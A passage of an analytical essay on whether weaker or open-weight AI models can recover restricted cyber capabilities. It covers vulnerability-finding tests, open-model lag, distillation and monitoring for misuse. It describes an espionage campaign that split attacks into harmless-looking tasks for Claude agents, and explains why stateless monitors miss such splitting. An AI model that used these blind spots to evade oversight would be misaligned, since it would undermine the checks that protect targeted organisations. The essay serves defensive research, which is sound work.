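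Opus 4.6 had no successes in Semgrep's test but succeeded every time in Vidoc's, where it worked through the file in chunks. This is some of the best evidence in this debate that dividing a task helps, because the model chose how to divide the file. But the tests also used different prompts, supporting software and tasks, so the comparison was not controlled. Semgrep's models had to rank the right flaw first, whereas each of Vidoc's agents could report whatever it found in its own chunk. The FreeBSD file was split into 42 chunks, so the right answer could have been one of many reports.

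The failures in Semgrep's test are also weaker evidence of Mythos Preview's superiority than they appear. A model that finds a flaw in 30% of its runs will miss it eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of their thousand OpenBSD runs examined the right file, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos Preview would have passed Semgrep's test.

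In all of these tests, people who knew the answer chose the function or file for the model to examine, whereas Anthropic's system had to choose among all the files itself. Semgrep makes this point about security companies in general, many of which have rushed to show that their tools can find a famous flaw after someone else has announced it. Such a demonstration means little unless the company also reports how many false alarms its tool raised.

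### AISLE's search without a chosen passage

Fort replied to this kind of objection with a deliberately simple program that scans an entire codebase. AISLE described it in *System Over Model*, published on the same day as Vidoc's test. For each file, a cheap model writes a short briefing, looks for flaws in the code, and then reviews its own findings several times. The program scans every file separately, so nobody has to guess where to look.

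Fort first ran six models three times each on the file containing the known FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm every time it was given the repaired function alone, but it raised none about this flaw when given the whole repaired file. Repeated review seems to have made its judgments much more accurate.

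He then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and all of AISLE's work for the article cost less than $100. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. AISLE ranked them by confidence and had people and AI coding assistants examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real, and FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some by the time of publication. FreeBSD's security team was investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years.

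This was a real search, and a small model did most of it, but the last step depended on other help. Fort does not say what share of the 30 to 40 were real. The article also gives no result for the OpenBSD flaw, which had separated the models most clearly. Fort acknowledges that the scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws AISLE has found with its full system. Because the scanner reads one file at a time, it can also easily miss a problem spread over several.

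In *System Over Model, Tested*, a security trainer who writes as clearbluejar independently ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. Neither model reported the known flaw on its first run. In repeated scans of the file containing the flaw, Gemma-4-31B caught it all 17 times, so its first miss was bad luck. GPT-OSS-20b kept the finding in 11 of 14 repeated reviews.

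Repeated runs did not eliminate the false alarms. Gemma's first run had marked 30 findings as valid, but when clearbluejar checked all 30 against the code, only one was a real defect. An additional automatic check using the same model cut the 30 to five, and it kept the known flaw when clearbluejar supplied it separately. This gives some support to the view that better orchestration helps, though someone still had to know what to add, and the remaining five needed checking by hand.

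### Newly discovered flaws

New discoveries avoid the doubt about hints that always remains when a model rediscovers a known flaw. In June, Fort made the broader claim of matching Mythos at finding flaws in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, but explicitly did not claim to match it at writing exploits. The claim was based on the flaws that software projects publicly credit to each company. FreeBSD credited three flaws to AISLE and three to Anthropic, and AISLE's came after the project had fixed the flaw Anthropic made famous. OpenSSL's April release credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported.

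These counts show that AISLE finds serious flaws without Mythos, but they are a poor measure of which system is better because they depend on how long and how hard each company looked. AISLE had been scanning such projects since mid-2025, and most of Anthropic's findings were not yet public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the company's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That figure also depends on effort, since the partners received up to $100 million in credits for the search.

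Specialists designed AISLE's full system, and it uses a range of models, which have included Anthropic's, rather than just small models following a simple plan. Its record is therefore evidence about what experts can do with public models. An amateur using the free scanner would presumably do worse.

In August, the security engineer Niels Provos gave an independent example in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). He describes a workflow in which a lead agent directs specialised agents and keeps a written record of the investigation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the workflow identified the OpenBSD flaw, which was in code Provos himself had added in 1998, but confirming the flaw took Claude Opus 4.6 and some manual steering. After Provos improved the workflow, it found previously unreported flaws and other significant bugs in four widely used projects. In one of them, the open-weight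 GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw and demonstrated it without manual steering. A smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, could not run the workflow.

Provos concludes that orchestration requires a minimum model quality, which widely available models now meet. His failed trial suggests that very small models do not yet meet it.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was similarly divided. It found a clear jump in the ability to write exploits but could not determine how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given budget, because spending on the search had risen at the same time. Epoch AI thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter. The two abilities are connected, because a model that can write an exploit for a suspected flaw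 can test whether the flaw is real instead of leaving that to someone else.

### Long operations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) directly tested whether models could finish multi-step tasks on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. The first range has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. No model completed the second range.

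That was an early version of Mythos Preview. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. The ranges had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how any of them would do against a well-defended network.

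Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half the total, but two copies could not simply split the task between them, because the steps come in sequence and an agent that cannot complete one never reaches the next. AISI compared individual models, so it remains unknown whether a team of weaker models could get further. An exclusive capability can also be lost when another frontier model catches up, and GPT-5.5 narrowed the gap in this way.

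Results on exploits show a similar gap. On ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 known flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21. Only one other model reached that level, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary supporting software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself, but academic researchers built both tests, and the ExploitBench team verified the results on its test.

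### Which premises gain support

The evidence in this dispute best supports the first premise, that the task divides into easier parts, at least for finding flaws. A codebase is already divided into files and functions, many flaws are visible within a single file or function, and combining the results mostly means listing them. Anthropic, AISLE and Vidoc all relied on this. Long operations lack this structure, and none of the tests divided one among weaker models.

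The evidence is mixed for the second premise, that permitted models can do every part. Small models can recognise some serious flaws, and a cheap scanner can cover a whole operating system, but sorting real flaws from false alarms still took stronger models, extra software or people. An expert has to design a scanner only once, which makes planning less of an obstacle. AISLE gives its simple scanner away, so later users start with the plan already made.

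The tests were not designed to measure refusals or monitoring, so they provide almost no evidence on the third and fourth premises. The fifth premise, that the route beats the alternatives, is hard to judge for finding flaws. Scanning with small models is cheap, but strong public models were already good at finding flaws, and checking false alarms could cost more than the small models save.

These results are also hard to call a recovery of a restricted capability, because Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws alone. Anthropic said it was most worried about the ability to build complete exploits, which AISLE and Vidoc did not reproduce. A direct test would give a team of weaker models the same exploit tasks or the same 32-step range, with no hints about where to begin, and count how many it finished.

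## How long smaller models stay behind

Rebuilding a restricted capability from weaker models is worthwhile only until a single model that anyone can use has it. For Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits, that point came after about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published in September, concluded that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete exploits on its own, and its safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests.

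The fifth premise, that decomposition beats the alternatives, therefore depends on how long people would otherwise have to wait.

### Three months or seven

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score and finding when a closed model, whose parameters the developer keeps private, first scored as high.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts general benchmark results from different years on one scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

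Epoch AI's October estimate covers only cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) identifies GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

Part of the difference between the three-month and seven-month lags comes from when the researchers measured them. A lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. GLM-5.3's parameters were due in late August, four or five months after GPT-5.5, and by mid-October it was about six months behind. Measured at release, the lags are roughly two months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and four or five for GLM-5.3.

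The lag also depends on the subject. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index in early 2026. Raschka puts Kimi K3, an earlier Kimi model, 95 days behind at release on general tests. But a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models in cybersecurity.

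Open-weight models do not always lag further in cybersecurity than they do overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 came out in June. It performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and similarly in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and about four months in cybersecurity.

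The choice of tests may matter more than the subject. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the difference can be:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public mathematics problems) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
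| PortBench (private programming test) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (public test of writing exploits) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On the first two tests, both models are close to full marks, so the scores can't reveal much of a gap. Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or not, but they can't do so for tests they have never seen. The last row is a reminder that a public test can still separate models if it is hard enough. (CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on Mythos Preview, so these scores measure ability and not what a customer would get.)

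Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier privately. A capability that a company withholds altogether would not appear in his figures until a public model had it.

### Long tasks and repeated success

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks that each test a particular skill. On a 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular skill or lost track of a long plan.

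Small differences in accuracy on single steps compound over long tasks, so smaller models should lag longer on those tasks. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 99% of single steps right has a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without an error, while one that gets 98% right has a 13% chance.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. This is an advance, but it doesn't show how reliably GLM-5.3 can repeat those successes.

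The lag also depends on which skill is tested. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, slightly above the 83.8% scored by Claude Mythos 5, which was then only two months old. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In the attempts to reproduce Mythos Preview's findings, cheaper models were also closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

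Tests on ordinary work give another reason to distrust small differences in score. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did well. But a high score doesn't guarantee good work from closed models either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its general index, both fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

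Some open-weight models are far too large to run on an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year. Someone who wants to run everything at home may therefore have to wait considerably longer than the headline estimates.

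### Falling prices

Once a capability exists, it quickly becomes cheaper. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the price falls about 13-fold in a year, to about 8% of what it was (0.53⁴).

Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score over time on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a slower but still steep decline in cost, five- to tenfold a year.

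Prices seem to fall fastest for the newest capabilities, which companies are also most likely to restrict. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026), citing Epoch AI in *AI智力进入大降价时代*, reports that these prices fall by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year. According to the article, Epoch AI cautions that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks, and that three years of data aren't enough to establish every trend.

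Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from a different tier, at about 15% of the cost per task. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a drop of that size would take about nine months. But GPT-6 Astra still shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in late October, less than a month before Sol came out.

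Cheap models make it more affordable to retry, vote and check, so falling prices help anyone who wants to combine them. They also undercut the reason for doing it. Suppose a combination needs ten calls to a small model to do the work of one call to a large one. A year later those ten calls will be cheaper, but there will probably be a small model that can do the work in one. Anyone who had built a system of cheap models to match GPT-6 Astra's overall performance could have replaced it with Sol in November. (Sol has safeguards of its own, so this would not have given them whatever OpenAI blocks.)

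Price was probably not the main obstacle for a determined attacker. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was the weakest of these models on that test.

### Learning from a stronger model

A weaker model can also partly catch up through distillation, by training on a stronger model's answers. In an experiment that Kaunismaa and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the stronger model had safeguards and gave only harmless answers, yet the weaker models trained on them still closed about 40% of the gap in a hazardous area of chemistry. The weaker models gained more when the stronger model was more capable. A better public model can therefore improve open-weight models even in subjects where its classifiers work as intended.

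Companies have started to treat distillation as a separate risk, and Claude Fable 5, for example, has classifiers against it. Distillation is harder for classifiers to detect than dangerous subjects are, because a harmless answer looks the same whether a student learns from it or a developer trains a model on it. Withholding a model works better because outsiders can't collect its answers, but it also prevents the company from selling them access.

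Sources disagree about how much protection this provides. In April 2026, a White House memorandum argued that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills. Both could be right, because developers don't rely on distillation alone. Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards against distillation can slow but not stop a competitor that trains its models this way.

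### What a few months are worth

Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a lag this short makes restriction nearly pointless. The article came out in June, after the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning about AI. Uren thought the agencies believed that nobody could reserve these capabilities for benign users any longer, and agreed with them. GLM-5.3 appeared less than two months later. AISI's measurements also support this view, with a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

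AISI nevertheless calls the lag "preparation time". Defenders with early access to a strong model can fix software flaws before attackers have a comparable model, and once a fix is installed, the flaw is useless to attackers whatever model they use. Fasano and colleagues defend restricting Mythos Preview on these grounds, citing the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that its vetted users found.

The number of flaws found overstates the benefit, however, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could exploit flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures strained emergency responders in October, despite the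 head start, but he thought the extra people and money going into repairs suggested that the system was working.

I still expect that the delay prevented some attacks, since the alternative was to give attackers and defenders the model on the same day.

 

Z.ai routinely publishes its models' parameters, but it held back GLM-5.3's for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Two weeks is enough time to improve a model's refusals, but very little time to fix the software it can attack.

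If a lag of a few months makes no difference to defenders, an attacker gains little by getting the capability that much earlier, and has little reason to build a complicated decomposition system instead of waiting. If the lag matters because defenders are using it to fix flaws, it also matters to the attacker, who has to act before the fixes arrive. It is therefore hard to argue both that restrictions are pointless because the lag is short and that decomposition is a serious threat to them.

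All of this applies best to software, which people can repair within months. In biology, preparation may mean developing a vaccine or building laboratory capacity, which could take longer, so the same delay would provide less protection. AISI also cautions that its cybersecurity results can't be extended to other capabilities.

If open-weight models keep lagging by two to seven months, as they have recently, one will match Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, between January and June 2027. A team that needed half a year to get a combination of weaker models working would probably finish after an open-weight model had already caught up. But AISLE published its simple scanner about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a few months is plenty of time for work that divides as easily as a search for flaws.

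## Monitoring one user across conversations and model tiers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that ran largely on its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to separate Claude agents. Every task looked legitimate by itself, and only the software kept track of the whole attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

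The fourth premise of the recovery argument is that nobody who could stop the work notices what the parts accomplish together. In this case the premise held long enough for some of the break-ins to succeed, then failed. Anthropic says the attack's "sustained nature" triggered detection. This suggests that evidence from many requests mattered, though the company doesn't explain further how it first detected the attack. Over the next ten days it traced the group's accounts and banned them as it found them.

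The campaign was unusually conspicuous, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations every second. It is unclear how much dividing the work helped, because the attackers also pretended to work for legitimate security firms, which Anthropic considers the key to getting Claude's cooperation. A strong model did the work throughout, so the campaign is no evidence that weaker models could have done it.

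A company can connect the parts of a task more easily when all the requests come from one known account. If it can't connect them in that case, it is unlikely to do so when someone uses several accounts.

### Why a stateless monitor misses the sum

A stateless monitor judges each request or conversation by itself, while a stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, conversations or accounts. A caterer and a user trying to work out the secret conference city can both ask whether the city is on the coast. A stateless monitor that reads only this question and its answer has to treat the two people alike.

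Suppose a monitor that checks each exchange separately flags 1% of questions of a certain kind, whoever asks them. If someone splits a harmful task into seven such questions, the monitor has about a 7% chance (1 − 0.99⁷) of flagging at least one. It has the same chance of flagging an honest person who asks seven similar questions, so the company can't use an alarm to tell the two apart. A better classifier would not help, because no single exchange contains the evidence.

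Real tasks seldom divide this cleanly. Some parts are suspicious in themselves, and a stateless monitor can catch those.

### A running judgement of one conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the whole conversation after each new message. In the sequential monitor that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model then estimates how likely it is that the messages so far, taken together, serve a harmful goal.

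*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared several monitors on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that Chen's team had already divided into parts. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen parts each. An AI agent worked through each task in a single conversation, and as it did, the monitor scored how suspicious the conversation looked from 1 to 10. A conversation was flagged once a score reached a set threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful tasks but also flags more harmless ones, so the researchers let each monitor flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

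| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, for its overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that another model picks from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that read only the latest message caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks, probably because the agent often did something plainly harmful before the last part. These tasks are therefore easier to catch than ones whose parts are harmful only in combination. Reading the whole conversation still cut the share of missed tasks from about 22% to 4%.

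The last column counts a flag only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal. Most of the badly timed flags were too early. The monitor that judged overall intent did worst on this measure, mainly because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. When adjusted for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judged actions. An early flag prevents the harm, but the company then has less evidence that it has caught the right person. Many of the early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected were on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves.

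Most of the monitors that judged actions also flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, but a refused request is still useful evidence for a company deciding whether to look at the rest of an account.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large service. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor in the second row would raise about 1,050 false alarms for each harmful conversation it caught. The test data are also artificial, since one open-weight model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated its tools. Pramod and colleagues caution that good scores on these data don't show how well a monitor would catch a user who is trying to avoid detection.

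Rereading everything also gets more expensive as a conversation grows. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, keep a running summary instead. A small language model turns each message into a list of numbers, and a second network uses it to update another list, h, which represents the conversation so far. The update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the summary before the new message, h̃ₜ is a proposed replacement that incorporates the message, and zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the replacement to use. A classifier then evaluates the new summary together with the new message. Each evaluation takes less than 20 milliseconds.

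Albrethsen and colleagues at the security company Highflame tested this on 800 harmless conversations and 210 in which someone gradually talked a model into a harmful answer. The detector had an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two leading open-weight safety classifiers. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful conversations that a detector flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct), so F1 alone isn't enough to calculate the false-alarm rate.

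A running summary can lose early evidence. If z were 0.2 at every step, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of an early entry would remain after ten more messages. The network learns to set z for each message and can keep what seems important, but it sets z before later messages arrive, so it may lose a question that seems trivial today and matters only because of another question next week.

### An inventory for each account

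To connect separate conversations, a company could store all of an account's messages and give them to a model at once. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this with Claude models on two sets of 54 scenarios. One set included attacks reworded so that no single session looked suspicious. A monitor that read the full history caught about half as large a share of attacks on that set as on the other, and so did a monitor that judged each session separately. The histories fit easily into the model's context window, so the full-history monitor missed attacks even though its input contained the evidence.

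A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious messages held up better. Azarafrooz warns that the test is small, uses unoptimized prompts, and supports only broad conclusions about which designs work.

Any memory of this kind has to decide which messages to keep before their importance is clear. Isak and Dressman designed their detector, Magnet, to avoid that decision. It works in four steps:

1. Experts list the components that someone would need for each kind of harm.
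2. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied.
3. Software adds these marks to the account's inventory, where they stay.
4. Once the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any one harm, the software flags the account.

The model reads the answers rather than the requests because a user can lie about why they are asking, but the answers still show what they received.

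Suppose a company wanted to know which accounts had gathered what they needed to open a lemonade stand. It lists five components and flags any account that has at least four:

| Session | Recipe | Price list | Sign | Permit form | Shopping list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning a summer drink | Yes | Yes | | | |
| 2. French homework | | | | | |
| 3. Designing a poster | | | Yes | | |
| 4. The same recipe again | Yes | | | | |
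| 5. Groceries for Saturday | | | | | Yes |
| **Inventory** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | | **Yes** |

The account reaches four components in session 5, although no single session supplied more than two. The French homework doesn't reduce the count, and the recipe counts only once even though the user asked for it twice. But a café owner who used the assistant for menus, signs and groceries would soon reach the same four components without planning to sell lemonade on the street.

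Isak and Dressman tested Magnet on 336 histories, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. They compared it with a detector that judged each session separately and with one that kept the 20 most suspicious messages. They don't give false-alarm rates, but their scores exactly fit an even split of 168 harmful and 168 harmless histories, which would mean the following:

| Detector | Harmful histories flagged | Harmless histories flagged |
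|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 (1.8%) |
| Memory of 20 messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 (3.6%) |

Connecting sessions clearly helped, since both detectors that did it caught far more than the one that didn't. The evidence that an inventory is better than a short memory is much weaker, because they differed by five histories, which could easily be chance. A separate test favoured Magnet more clearly. When Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one attack session 25 times, the short memory's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

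At the scale of a real service, false alarms would again far outnumber correct ones. Among a million accounts of which 100 were harmful, Magnet would catch 75 and wrongly flag about 36,000. If a second check were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 56 harmful accounts and about 1,300 harmless ones would still be flagged. Human reviewers could handle that number, but the two checks would have missed almost half of the harmful accounts.

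Inventories also become less informative over time if old entries are never deleted. Suppose an ordinary customer has a 5% chance each month of receiving each lemonade component, independently of the others. The chance that the customer has received at least four of the five is about 0.003% after a month and 14% after a year. Deleting old entries would reduce false alarms, but the company would then miss anyone who gathered the components slowly.

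Magnet can only find harms that experts have listed in advance, and the attacks in the test covered just two. Its scores also don't show whether it flagged an account before the last component arrived. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but also more false alarms. The company would also need a lower threshold to catch a user who gets some components elsewhere, such as from an open-weight model, because those components never enter the inventory.

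### What OpenAI and Anthropic do with account records

OpenAI says that flagged activity on GPT-5.6 can trigger a review of other relevant conversations in the same account. This helps the company distinguish persistent misuse from honest security work.

A review that starts with a flag can't catch a task whose parts all look harmless, because none of them raises a flag. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* also describes automated systems that compare conversations to find signs of misuse that no single exchange would reveal. These systems matter most for decomposition, but OpenAI gives little detail about how they work. It reports that its real-time monitors caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test, but gives no such figures for account-level enforcement.

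When an account reaches a risk threshold, OpenAI examines it further with automated systems and sometimes with human reviewers. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, withdraw the most sensitive capabilities or close the account. The measures short of closure do less harm to a wrongly flagged user than an automatic ban would. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag some valuable defensive work.

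One account can also represent thousands of people, for example when a business builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API. The business can attach a safety identifier to each request so that OpenAI can tell the business's users apart. Without these identifiers, requests from many harmless people could look like one person gathering components.

Anthropic has concentrated on keeping the records needed for this monitoring. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring that all prompts and answers for its strongest models be kept for 30 days, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Until then, some business customers had zero data retention arrangements, under which Anthropic kept neither. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and similar campaigns only by examining many requests together.

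Retaining data makes such a search possible but doesn't show how well it works. Anthropic has not published figures for its 30-day policy like those for Magnet, so outsiders can't tell how many divided tasks the search catches. Under the 30-day limit, routine records of a project lasting several months would also never all exist at once, although Anthropic can keep data its systems have flagged for longer.

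### Joining records from several tiers

When someone divides a task among model tiers, a monitor assigned to one model gets only part of the evidence. One monitor could review answers from Fable 5.2 while another reviews answers from Opus 5, and each set could look harmless on its own.

Isak and Dressman used a single model family in each run, and they leave the case of a user who chooses a different model for each part of a task to future work. Pramod and colleagues used one agent model for every task. OpenAI is well placed to monitor a user across tiers, because it uses a common monitor design for Sol, Terra and Luna and takes action against accounts rather than individual models. It is unclear whether OpenAI examines an account's Sol and Luna conversations together.

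To keep one record of a user across several tiers, a company would need to recognise that user in its app, its API and other companies' clouds. It would also need to store which model wrote each answer, even within one conversation, because with fallback Fable 5.2 may answer the first question and Opus 4.8 the second.

The record would have to describe answers from different models in the same terms. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for Sol and Terra and doesn't use them on Luna, so the classifiers' raw outputs can't be added up directly. Magnet's approach would transfer more easily because it needs only the text of the answers. It would still have to judge quality, since a component from a weak model may not work, and counting every attempt as a success would overstate what the user had obtained.

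Finally, the company would have to keep records for its weaker models too, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require this for every customer. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to the Fable and Mythos models released since June. Organisations with zero data retention can still use other Claude models on their old terms. Since they choose the setting separately for each workspace, an organisation could leave a month of records from Fable 5.2 and none from Opus 5.5. The rule also doesn't follow ability exactly. It covers Mythos 5.1 but not Opus 5.5, which scored higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's consumer plans don't have this gap, since the company already stored those conversations.

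Monitoring weaker models is also expensive relative to their price. At GPT-5.6's launch prices, having Luna read every answer once would cost $1 per million tokens, not counting Luna's own output. That would add about 3% to the price of Sol's output but 17% to the price of Luna's.

Even a complete record of a user's conversations with a company's models might lack the most revealing conversation, the one used to plan how to divide the task and to combine the results. In most of the experiments on refused tasks, an open-weight model did this work. If that model runs on the user's own computer, the company receives only the parts and has to infer the plan from them.

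### The privacy cost

Most of the conversations a company stores for this purpose belong to people who have done nothing wrong. These conversations may include medical records, legal advice or unpublished research. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing such data would break privacy rules, and that companies such as Microsoft restricted internal use of them. Despite the headline, Anthropic still keeps data for 30 days by default.

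By default, no Anthropic employee can read a user's conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. These rules reduce the risk of casual snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic to follow them and to keep intruders out.

A company could store less by deleting the conversations and keeping only an inventory of the dangerous components each user appears to have obtained. But reviewers then couldn't check whether a flag was correct, and the company couldn't search old sessions for a newly recognised danger. Such a list about a named person is also sensitive, especially if some of the entries are wrong.

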